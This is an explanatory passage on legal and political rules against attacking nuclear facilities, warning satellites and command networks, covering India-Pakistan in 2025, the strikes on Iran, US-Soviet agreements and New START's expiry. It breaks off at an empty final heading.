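Neither country has carried out a confirmed attack on the other's nuclear installations since they signed the agreement, but the first three major crises after the signing did little to test it.

In the Kargil war of 1999, Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but did not let its air force cross the line. In 2001–02, after gunmen attacked India's parliament, both countries massed troops along the border for months. They still exchanged lists on 1 January 2002, and the standoff ended without a war. In 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, Indian aircraft struck near Balakot in Pakistan and Pakistan retaliated from the air. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) notes that neither side directly targeted sensitive military infrastructure.

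In May 1998, on the day of its first nuclear tests, Pakistan told India's high commissioner that it had intelligence of a planned attack on its nuclear sites, and it suspected Israeli involvement. India replied that it stood by the agreement, Israel denied any plan, and the United States concluded that an attack was unlikely. Mehmood credits the agreement with ending fears of such attacks, but seven years after it took effect, Pakistan evidently did not trust it. The agreement did give India a specific promise to repeat, which may have helped a little.

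### What India struck in May 2025

The fighting in May 2025 came much closer to nuclear sites. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine places it described as terrorist infrastructure. The two countries had exchanged lists of their nuclear installations four months earlier, according to ABC News' *Pakistan and India conduct annual exchange of lists of nuclear assets*.

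After three days of drone and missile attacks, India hit at least 11 military sites on the night of 9–10 May. Commercial satellite images confirmed attacks on most of the air bases India named, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), political scientist Christopher Clary's reconstruction of the fighting for the Stimson Center. Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at Indian bases, and a ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of 10 May.

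The most sensitive target was Nur Khan air base, outside Islamabad. It is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, though the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. An official quoted in a Reuters report republished by BusinessWorld said the attack damaged two roofs and the hangar of a refuelling aircraft. An Indian officer said it hit a command centre.

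| Place | What happened | Covered by the agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nur Khan air base | India struck it | Not as an air base; nuclear planning offices nearby do not clearly qualify either |
| Sargodha air base | India cratered its runway | Only if it held nuclear material |
| Kirana Hills, near Sargodha | Possible impact on a hillside; India denies targeting the hills | Probably, if nuclear warheads or material are there |

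The peace institute SIPRI, quoted in The Tribune, judged that India had attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". None of the confirmed strikes clearly broke the agreement, but some may have threatened Pakistan's ability to use its weapons.

### The Kirana Hills rumours

Kirana Hills is widely believed to contain tunnels for storing nuclear warheads. Soon after the fighting, social media users claimed that India had hit the site and caused a radiation leak. Some shared a supposed Pakistani government bulletin confirming the leak, but Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that the bulletin was fake. At least one video said to show the strike came from another conflict. India's director general of air operations denied that India had attacked the hills.

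The IAEA told an Indian news agency that, on the information it had, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan" (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA*, 15 May 2025). This is good evidence against a leak, but it does not show that nothing hit the hills. A missile could strike bare rock, or even the outside of a tunnel, without releasing radiation.

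Clary's Stimson Center paper, published later that month, found minimal evidence of a strike. In July the imagery analyst Damien Symon marked what he identified as an Indian impact in the Kirana Hills on June satellite images, according to Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025). The headline overstates his evidence. Symon said the impact was on a hillside with "nothing of value" there, RNA Media reported.

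An Indian weapon may have landed in the hills, but there is no good evidence that it hit a warhead store. It could have been a stray from the attack on Sargodha or, as *Business Today* suggested, a deliberate warning. The agreement does not clearly prohibit such a warning, because a missile fired at an empty slope beside a warhead store is arguably not "aimed at" damaging the store.

### Did the agreement restrain them?

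Some of the 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials McClafferty interviewed think the agreement held in 2025 and kept both sides away from nuclear sites. Mehmood argues that a treaty ban might have this effect because commanders can no longer treat a reactor as an ordinary target and must ask political leaders for permission, which leaves more time for diplomacy.

But both countries had strong reasons to avoid nuclear sites even without the agreement. An attack could spread fallout over a densely populated region, possibly including the attacker's own territory, and it would invite an attack in return. India did not bomb Kahuta in the 1980s, before the agreement took effect. In 2025, bombing a reactor would not have served India's aims, which were first to punish Pakistan for the Pahalgam killings and then to weaken its air force.

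India's choice of targets fits both explanations. It was willing to hit air bases with possible nuclear roles but apparently not places that held nuclear material. The agreement makes roughly the same distinction, and attacking places that hold nuclear material also carries a much higher risk of fallout and nuclear retaliation.

The strongest evidence that the agreement has restrained targeting would be an Indian or Pakistani target list from which planners had removed a useful target because the agreement covered it. Standing orders that cited the agreement's lists of protected sites, or testimony from officers who had turned down a strike because of those lists, would also help. A comparison showing that attackers spared listed sites but not unlisted ones of equal danger and military value would help too. None of this evidence is public, and Mehmood acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify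 what is in either country's war plans.

Mutual fear probably explains most of the restraint. The agreement may have helped a little by giving both sides a clear rule and a reason to expect the other to follow it. But neither country is known to have faced a war in which obeying it meant giving up an important military advantage, so its long record is weaker evidence of its effect than it appears.

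### Proposals to extend it

Mehmood wants India and Pakistan to agree that the ban covers cyber-attacks, either in a separate treaty or through an informal understanding. The agreement's words "any action" already seem broad enough to cover malware meant to wreck centrifuges. Spying is harder to deal with, because an intruder who copies a plant's files may also be preparing to sabotage it. According to Asianet Newsable, SIPRI's 2026 yearbook dates the first known use of cyber operations in an armed conflict between the two countries to May 2025.

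He also proposes a joint commission to settle questions such as the status of unlisted sites and unfinished reactors. In 1999, India and Pakistan recognised the need for a consultative body but never created one.

India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic centres in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan refused both times. Its conventional forces are weaker than India's, and it relies partly on the threat of nuclear retaliation against such targets to deter an Indian invasion. In 1994 it asked India to pull back troops, long-range artillery, missiles and strike aircraft in return, and India did not agree. Other proposals would add large dams. Akhtar and Neog urge caution about any expansion because they think the agreement's narrow scope and simplicity have helped it last.

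The agreement's omission of command systems is the more obvious gap after Nur Khan. McClafferty points out that the agreement does not deal with bases where conventional and nuclear forces are close together, but she does not propose an amendment to cover command posts. Such an amendment would be difficult to write, because Pakistan would have to decide which headquarters to disclose, and India would want to know whether protecting one also protected the air base next door. Coordinates rounded to the nearest minute could not reliably separate Nur Khan from the nuclear planning offices about a kilometre away.

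## Attempts at a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities

The Israeli raid that alarmed Pakistan in 1981 also led governments to seek a worldwide ban on such attacks. On 7 June that year, Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, applied to Osirak.

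Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. But on 19 June, in Resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it and described it as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The resolution imposed no sanctions.

Resolution 487 applied the Charter's existing limits on force to one attack, so it gave other states no new duty. Iran told the IAEA in 2026 that the resolution had obliged Israel to refrain from any such attack in future, according to *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* in the Iranian state newspaper Iran Daily. Even Israel's duty is open to dispute, because the Council "called upon" it to refrain, which is weaker than an order.

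The attacks continued. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr between 1984 and 1987, the United States hit Iraq's nuclear research centre in 1991, and in 2007 Israel destroyed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. Carlson observes that most such attacks hit facilities that had not yet started operating. Horibe's *Multilateral Negotiations on a Treaty for the Prohibition of Armed Attacks* describes Russia's 2022 attack as the first on a working nuclear power station. Many of the attackers wanted to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons, and bombing an unfinished reactor does that without spreading much radiation. A rule meant only to prevent contamination would therefore not cover most of the attacks.

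### Why the Geneva talks failed

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating forum that works by consensus, took up a ban on attacking nuclear facilities in the early 1980s. It was already discussing a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Few governments thought such weapons important. Zaleski (2023), in *New types and systems of WMD*, recounts that Dutch working papers reached sceptical conclusions about them in 1970 and that the disarmament forum of the time endorsed those conclusions. Sweden argued that an army could get the same effect by bombing a reactor, and wanted the treaty to prohibit that too.

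Delegations then disagreed about which facilities to protect. One option was to list the protected types, as India and Pakistan later did. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states vote, favoured a ban covering every installation "devoted to peaceful purposes". Such a ban would protect even enrichment plants, though destroying one would release little radiation and might delay a weapons programme by years.

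The other option was to protect only facilities whose destruction would cause mass contamination, such as large power reactors and reprocessing plants. This suited a treaty on radiological weapons, but it required an estimate of how much radioactive material each attack would release. A United Nations working paper from the talks shows that this was hard to estimate because national safety standards differed greatly and engineers had designed plants to survive earthquakes and aircraft crashes, not bombs. Two reactors of the same size might therefore release very different amounts.

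By 1991 a subgroup was still looking for common ground between avoiding mass destruction and not creating "undue military advantages", as IAEA's *Prohibition of all armed attacks against nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes* (1991) records. The worry was that a state might gain such an advantage by making bomb material at a protected site. Carlson reports that one proposed solution was to protect only facilities under IAEA safeguards. That would have excluded secret plants and most of the weapons plants of nuclear-armed states.

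The IAEA offered the Conference technical help in February 1988. Five months later the Conference replied that it appreciated the offer and would keep it under review, but the agency had heard nothing more by August 1991, and the Conference never produced a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1989) declared armed attacks "of any kind" on nuclear facilities tantamount to using radiological weapons, which poorly describes an attack on an empty reactor building.

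A better technical definition would probably not have saved the talks, because governments wanted the treaty for different purposes. A ban based on harm could satisfy those trying to protect civilians from fallout, but it offered much less to those trying to protect their nuclear industries from a raid like the one on Osirak.

### The IAEA resolutions and the African treaty

Governments did agree on several weaker texts and one binding regional rule.

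| Text | What it provides | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council Resolution 487, 1981 | Condemns the Osirak raid and calls on Israel not to repeat it | Authoritative on that raid, but not a general rule |
| IAEA General Conference resolution, 1985 | Considers any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, or threat of one, a violation of international law | Not binding; evidence of what states think the law is |
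| IAEA General Conference resolution, 1990 | Recognises that an attack on a safeguarded facility, working or unfinished, would require immediate Security Council action | Not binding, and cannot compel the Council |
| African treaty, Article 11 | Bars parties from action aimed at an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone | Binding on parties |

Iran asked the IAEA to consider attacks on nuclear facilities in 1985, while Iraq was bombing Bushehr. Iran had itself attacked Osirak in 1980, damaging some buildings around the reactor. The draft resolution, IAEA's *Protection of nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes against armed attacks* (1985), lists 11 sponsors, including Iran, Argentina and Brazil. Argentina and Brazil were then outside the NPT and had nuclear programmes to protect.

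Officials quote the 1985 resolution most often. It states that an attack on a peaceful nuclear facility "constitutes a violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter", but its next paragraph urges states to adopt binding rules promptly. The two paragraphs are consistent if the first refers mainly to starting a war, which the Charter already restricts. A new treaty would still have been useful for states already at war, when the laws of war determine which targets are lawful.

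The 1990 resolution was first tested within four months, when the US-led coalition bombed nuclear installations in Iraq. The IAEA's director general raised the bombing with the agency's 35-member Board of Governors in February 1991, but by August the Board had not discussed it in light of the resolution. The General Conference's decision in IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009) only "noted" the older texts. The NPT's 2010 review conference called on all states to abide by that decision, although it placed almost no obligations on them.

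Article 11 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, which created the African nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996, is much stronger. It covers attacks "by conventional or other means" and has no exception for military necessity. But it binds only the African states that have joined. The nuclear powers that sign the treaty's protocols promise not to use or test nuclear weapons in the zone but do not accept Article 11, so it would not restrain the kind of outside power that bombed Osirak. Africa also has only one working nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa, and no war between African states has tested the rule.

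*Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), suggests more bilateral and regional agreements as an interim measure. These would suit neighbours who fear fallout from each other's facilities, but would be less useful to a country whose likely attacker is a thousand kilometres away.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Both countries began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. The table lists the main sites, based on safeguards records in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

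| Site | When hit | Safeguards status | Radiation | Attacker's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natanz, two enrichment plants | June 2025, March 2026 | Declared, with nuclear material before the 2025 attacks | Contamination inside in 2025; no rise outside | To stop an alleged weapons programme |
| Fordow, enrichment plant | June 2025 | Same | No rise outside | Same |
| Isfahan, conversion and fuel plants | June 2025 | Same | No rise outside | Same |
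| Khondab, unfinished research reactor | June 2025 | Declared, no nuclear material | None expected | To prevent plutonium production |
| Khondab, heavy water plant | June 2025, March 2026 | Not a nuclear facility under IAEA rules | No declared nuclear material to release | General aim of preventing an Iranian bomb |
| Ardakan, uranium ore processing | March 2026 | Not on the list of declared facilities | No rise outside | Same |
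| Bushehr, power station grounds | March and April 2026 | Declared, working reactor | No rise reported | No specific reason reported |
| Darkhovin, unfinished power station | July 2026 | Declared, no nuclear material at last visit | No risk expected | No specific reason reported |

Vice President J. D. Vance described the American strikes of June 2025 as "very narrowly tailored" to destroying Fordow and dismantling the alleged weapons programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). In 2026, the White House again listed preventing an Iranian bomb among its aims. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said there was no evidence of Iran building a bomb, but that its stock of highly enriched uranium and its refusal to give inspectors full access caused serious concern.

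The 2025 attacks did heavy damage. World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reported that Israel had destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's main power supply and back-up generators. The attacks caused little radiation outside the sites because enrichment plants hold uranium, which is far less radioactive than used reactor fuel. The gas in the centrifuges is dangerous mostly to people nearby, since it forms a corrosive acid in moist air.

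In 2026 the attackers began to hit other kinds of sites. Israel's military confirmed on 27 March that it had struck the heavy water plant at Khondab and a uranium processing plant. Heavy water, which is not radioactive, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. Al Arabiya's *Iran’s heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reported that the IAEA had found the Khondab plant severely damaged and out of operation. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, noted that the attackers had also hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj for a second time. IAEA inspectors had monitored such workshops under the 2015 nuclear deal but had been unable to visit them since 2021.

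Bushehr was far more dangerous because it has a working reactor. One strike in March destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, and on 4 April a projectile fragment killed a worker at the site. Grossi had warned on 2 March that a serious radiological release in the region could require evacuating areas as large as major cities (IAEA, 2026). Article 56 restricts attacks this close to a working reactor even when the reactor is not the target, but it binds neither the United States nor Israel.

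The bombing of Darkhovin on the night of 18–19 July carried the least risk of radiation and was the hardest to justify as an attack on a weapons programme. Construction of the present reactor began in 2022, and the IAEA described the project as at a "very early" stage. Middle East Eye's *Iran accuses US of violating international law after strike on nuclear plant* (2026) reported no American explanation for choosing it. A ban based on the harm caused by an attack would not cover Darkhovin, but the 1990 IAEA resolution does because it mentions safeguarded facilities under construction.

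The war also reached nuclear sites outside Iran. A drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, forcing staff to use diesel generators, but radiation stayed normal. In March the IAEA had checked reports of strikes around Dimona in Israel and found no sign of damage to the nuclear research centre there, according to International SOS's *IAEA monitoring recent developments at nuclear-related sites, no abnormal radiation levels detected* (2026). Dimona's reactor is not under safeguards, so a ban limited to safeguarded facilities would not cover it.

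### What happened to inspection

IAEA inspectors left Iran in June 2025 for their own safety. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation a week after the fighting ended, but in September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the IAEA Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. It continued to admit inspectors to most of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, arguing in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

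Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The IAEA no longer knows where this uranium is. In February 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit when the 2025 attacks began. By June 2026 inspectors had managed to return only to Bushehr.

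### What states did about the attacks

Iran drafted a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities for the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025, with support from Russia, China and others, but withdrew it before a vote. Western diplomats said the United States had threatened to cut the agency's funding if the conference adopted it.

Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, complain in nuclear-news' *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026) that neither the Security Council nor the IAEA had condemned the attacks by April 2026. The Council had, however, condemned Iran's retaliation against its Gulf neighbours. Its response differed from 1981 because the United States, which can veto any Council resolution, was one of the attackers this time. The 1990 resolution relies on the Council to act,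 so it offers little protection against an attack by a permanent member or a close ally of one.

Grossi has taken a firmer line than the Board. In June 2026 he told the Board that an attack on any facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026). After the Darkhovin strike, Iran asked both Grossi and the Board to condemn the United States, and Grossi called for military restraint near all nuclear sites. In September the Board passed another resolution on Iran. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, reported that Russia and China joined Iran in calling the draft illegal (*Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution*, 2026).

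The 2022 NPT review conference considered a draft final document that expressed "grave concern" at attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, but failed to adopt it because of a dispute over wording on Zaporizhzhia. The next review conference fell in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. These conferences decide by consensus, so the United States and Iran could each block any text about the strikes.

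Iran and its supporters have since turned to joint statements. PressTV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran, Russia, China and 12 other countries declared that nobody should attack or threaten safeguarded peaceful facilities under any circumstances. PressTV's *Twelve countries warn against normalizing attacks on peaceful nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran and 11 others warned in October against accepting such attacks as normal. These statements create no legal duties. Russia's sincerity is also doubtful, since its troops attacked and still occupy the Zaporizhzhia plant, which is under safeguards too.

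### Should safeguards protect a site from attack?

A state under safeguards gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants, reports how much material each one holds and lets inspectors in to check. Some of this information becomes public. The agency's June 2026 report, for example, lists all of Iran's declared facilities by location. If an enemy may still bomb those facilities, the state has helped a possible attacker without gaining any safety, and it would do better to hide its next plant. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq built a large secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war.

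Iran's behaviour since 2025 supports this argument, though less clearly than Iran suggests. It reduced inspectors' access in February 2021, more than four years before the first attacks. Access is also one of the few things Iran can still bargain with, so fear of another attack may not be its only reason for withholding it.

The argument against immunity is that the NPT allows a member to enrich uranium under inspection, build up a large stock and then leave the treaty with three months' notice. A ban on attacking plants under safeguards would protect the member while it did most of the work of making a bomb. The IAEA resolutions are based on the assumption that safeguards reliably show whether a programme is peaceful. But on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and said the agency could not verify that Iran had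 not diverted nuclear material.

This is a serious objection to protecting enrichment plants, but it does not justify bombing the grounds of Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel under inspection, or a power station that was years from completion. It also assumes that bombing works better than inspection. The strikes wrecked much of Iran's equipment but left the uranium that caused most of the concern unaccounted for.

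Limiting the ban to safeguarded facilities would at least reward openness. Syria never declared al-Kibar to the IAEA, so Israel could have attacked it without breaking such a rule. Drafters could go further and suspend a site's protection when the IAEA's Board finds that the agency can no longer verify what happens there. But governments would then treat a Board vote as permission to bomb. Board members might hesitate to report a violation, and the accused state would have even less reason to let inspectors back in.

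Requiring the Security Council to authorise each attack would avoid that problem. But the UN Charter already requires authorisation for any use of force outside self-defence, and Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 without it.

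## Rules protecting satellites, warning systems and command networks

Between 1971 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements affecting the systems each used to watch the other and command its own forces, though they never signed a ban on bombing each other's reactors. Their motive was strategic, since a government that suddenly loses sight of its rival's missiles, or loses contact with its own, may conclude that an attack has begun and fire first.

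### A duty to report interference, 1971

In the accidents agreement of September 1971, each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to announce any planned missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects an unidentified object, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications. The requirement applies if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

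The article requires a government whose radar screens have gone blank to contact the other government, which can then explain or deny the interference. It does not prohibit the interference itself. Making contact may tell an attacker that the interference has worked, so a government that already believes an attack is under way might prefer to stay silent, and the agreement cannot force it to make contact.

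### National technical means, 1972

National technical means are the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check that others are keeping a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first promised not to interfere with them in May 1972, in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and in an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Krepon, an American arms control analyst, calls these the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites.

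Later treaties repeated the promise in almost the same words. Under Article X of the 2010 *New START Treaty*, each side must use its technical means of verification in line with international law, must not interfere with the other side's, and must not use concealment that impedes verification.

No treaty defines which satellites the promise of non-interference covers. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space, explain that both countries wanted the term left vague because this protected their intelligence sources, left room for new technology and kept a potential cheater unsure what the other side could see. Many satellites could qualify. Missile-warning satellites observe test launches, for example, and GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Gleason and Riesbeck argue that, in practice, the promise grew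 to cover all of the other side's military and intelligence satellites.

Neither power could be confident that a given satellite was unprotected, and in peacetime neither had much reason to find out. The vague definition therefore broadened this rule, whereas vague definitions in the submarine and incendiary rules let armed forces avoid complying.

The promise also helped settle whether spy satellites were legitimate. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration against using satellites to collect intelligence over foreign territory. The ABM Treaty accepted collecting intelligence this way for verification, but some Soviet lawyers still considered spying from orbit for other purposes unlawful in 1979. Gleason and Riesbeck warn that a state might again regard interference as legitimate if the satellites were finding and tracking targets for an attack.

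A radar satellite that counts missile launchers for a treaty can also supply images that AI targeting software uses to find launchers to destroy, so a rule protecting the satellite protects both uses. New START limited this danger a little because its ban on concealment did not apply to cover or concealment at bases for land-based missiles, or to shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

### Ships at sea, 1972

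American and Soviet warships constantly followed each other during the Cold War, sometimes close enough to collide. The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement allowed this surveillance to continue but regulated how the ships behaved. Raynova (2016) lists the agreement's main provisions in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. A surveillance ship must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. The two governments review the agreement every year.

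The agreement contributes the idea that one military may spy on another if it stays far enough away that the spying does not look like the start of an attack. It does not mention satellites or command networks.

### Command and control networks, 1989

The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989) went further. It covers four kinds of behaviour, including accidental entry into the other side's territory, careless use of lasers, and interference with command and control networks. It defines such interference as "actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the operation" of the signals and transmission systems a side uses to control its personnel and equipment.

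The ban applies only in peacetime, when the forces of the two countries are operating close to each other, and only if the interference could injure people or damage equipment. Article VI then sets out what happens:

1. Forces that detect dangerous interference may inform the forces they believe are causing it.
2. If those forces establish that they are responsible, they must quickly stop.

An annex supplies radio frequencies and set phrases for these exchanges, including a request to investigate and end dangerous interference. If an American ship's jamming exercise cuts a Soviet destroyer off from its aircraft, the destroyer's captain can call the American captain without waiting for diplomats. A joint military commission meets at least once a year to consider whether the two sides are complying.

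The definition protects a network whether or not it is nuclear. The radio link of a missile regiment therefore has the same protection as that of a tank battalion, and neither government has to reveal which links would carry a launch order. This is an advantage because, as General Shanahan has pointed out, many ordinary military networks feed into nuclear command.

But the same breadth makes the rule hard to extend to wartime, because armies routinely jam enemy radios in combat and would not give up jamming tank battalions to protect missile regiments' communications.

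The agreement also leaves out much that matters for nuclear forces. An early-warning radar may fall outside the definition because it collects information and does not itself control troops. The agreement excludes spacecraft from the equipment it covers. The phrase "in proximity" to the other side's forces fits two ships within sight of each other, but it hardly fits a hacker working from another continent.

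### Why non-interference lasted

The promise not to interfere with technical means of verification survived the end of détente, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the end of several treaties that contained it. Both powers depended on their satellites to count missiles and to warn of an attack, and either could expect to lose its own satellites if it blinded the other's.

A satellite's owner would also notice interference. In late 1975 an intense infrared source in the Soviet Union repeatedly dazzled American missile-warning satellites, and some people suspected a laser weapon. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. The satellites' operators had seen the effect immediately but needed longer to identify the cause, so a channel for asking questions was useful.

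Compliance was also fairly easy, because damaging a satellite in peacetime would have gained either side little and might have started a crisis. The two countries never fought a war in which one needed to stop the other's satellites from finding its troops, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the promise in one.

*Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), a paper from the American research organisation CNA, found that the taboo against physically attacking satellites was holding. It identified cyber-attacks on space systems and the military use of civilian satellites as greater concerns. Ukraine's forces, for instance, relied on commercial satellites for images and communications, which gave Russia a motive to interfere that the superpowers had lacked in peacetime.

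### What lapsed in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its numerical limits for at least another year, but the United States did not respond (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Accepting the proposal would have kept the limits on weapons but not the promise about satellites. The day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation* (2026) that it considered neither country still bound by any of the treaty's obligations.

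Several other commitments did not depend on New START.

| Commitment | Position after 5 February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| New START's bans on interference and concealment | Lapsed |
| Non-interference clause in the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | Separate from New START; covers only the means of checking that treaty |
| 1971 accidents agreement | In force in January 2020; no known withdrawal since |
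| 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement | Same |
| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | Same |
| Notification of long-range missile launches | Continues |
| 1967 Outer Space Treaty | In force; requires "due regard" for other states' interests in space |

The 2020 dates come from *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, an inventory by Russia Matters, a Harvard project. Gleason and Riesbeck called New START's clause the only binding ban on interference between the two powers. They overlooked the 1974 treaty, though its clause is much narrower. According to CSIS's *A New Era*, the promise not to interfere ended as it applied to verifying New START.

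The Outer Space Treaty is a weak substitute. Many scholars think that deliberately interfering with another country's satellite would breach the duty of due regard. But the treaty does not say so, and it calls for consultation about harmful activities instead of banning them.

If something now blinds an early-warning satellite, intelligence analysts could suspect that an attack is under way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). They could have suspected this before February too, but the treaty gave them some reason to consider an accident first, and it gave the two sides a standing commission where they could raise complaints. Gleason and Riesbeck add that military lawyers can no longer cite the treaty to slow down an officer who wants to jam a satellite in a crisis.

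Replacing the promise of non-interference would be easier than replacing the limits on warheads. Gleason and Riesbeck suggested a separate agreement on non-interference, perhaps a political memorandum that would not need the US Senate's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* includes non-interference in a proposed interim deal that would be verified by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. A memorandum could easily restore the old practice, but with no weapons limits to verify, the two sides would have to justify protecting satellites for their role in warning. That might produce a better rule, since warning matters most in a crisis.

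### The strikes on Russian early-warning radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two stations in Russia's missile-warning system. Satellite photographs showed damage at the station near Armavir, in southern Russia. The other station, near Orsk and about 1,500 km from the front, had no clear signs of serious damage.

An American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States was concerned about the strikes and that the stations had not supported Russia's war. A Ukrainian official told the paper that the stations monitored Ukrainian drones and missiles.

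Simple geometry helps to judge the Ukrainian claim. The curve of the Earth hides low objects from a radar on the ground. In normal air, the radar's horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the target's height in metres. A drone flying at 100 metres is therefore hidden beyond about 41 km, while a ballistic missile at a height of 50 km stays above the horizon out to about 920 km.

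Ukraine had recently begun firing American ATACMS missiles, which climb to about that height, at targets in Crimea. Armavir is about 550 km from central Crimea, so its radars could plausibly have detected the missiles, but not distant drones. Orsk was too far away to detect either. The calculation makes Armavir a more plausible military objective than Orsk, but it does not prove that Russia used Armavir's data against Ukraine.

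None of the US–Soviet agreements prohibited the strikes. Ukraine had been a party to START I, which contained the non-interference clause, but that treaty expired in 2009. The 1971, 1972 and 1989 agreements place duties on Washington and Moscow. At most, the 1971 agreement might have required Russia to notify the United States if Moscow had thought the damage risked war between them.

Ukraine also lacked the superpowers' reason for restraint, because it has no nuclear forces and no missile-warning system for Russia to blind in return. From Kyiv's point of view, a radar that might help Russia intercept its missiles was a useful target. The United States faced much of the nuclear risk, because Russia might misread an American missile test or a false alarm if it had gaps in its warning coverage.

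Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, but the damage was limited and Russia had other radars and satellites. A campaign against the whole network would test its restraint much more.

A future US–Russian agreement could bar each side from helping others attack warning systems, much as India and Pakistan have agreed not to take "indirect" action against each other's nuclear sites. That would give Washington a legal reason to withhold targeting intelligence from partners, but it would not stop a partner that builds its own drones and can find the radars on a public map.

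### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Cyber operations make the problem of outsiders worse, because a state can attack a network without sending anything physical across a border. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their international obligations by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or impairing its services to the public.

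The norm would cover malware that disabled the cooling systems of a civilian reactor. It fits NC3 poorly, because a missile-warning network doesn't provide a service to the public in the ordinary sense. The norm also doesn't restrict spying, because spying causes no damage.

The norm has not prevented attacks on the infrastructure it most clearly covers. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on it, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Other governments can cite the norm when they condemn such an attack, but it has no procedure for deciding who was responsible.

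### How spying can look like an attack

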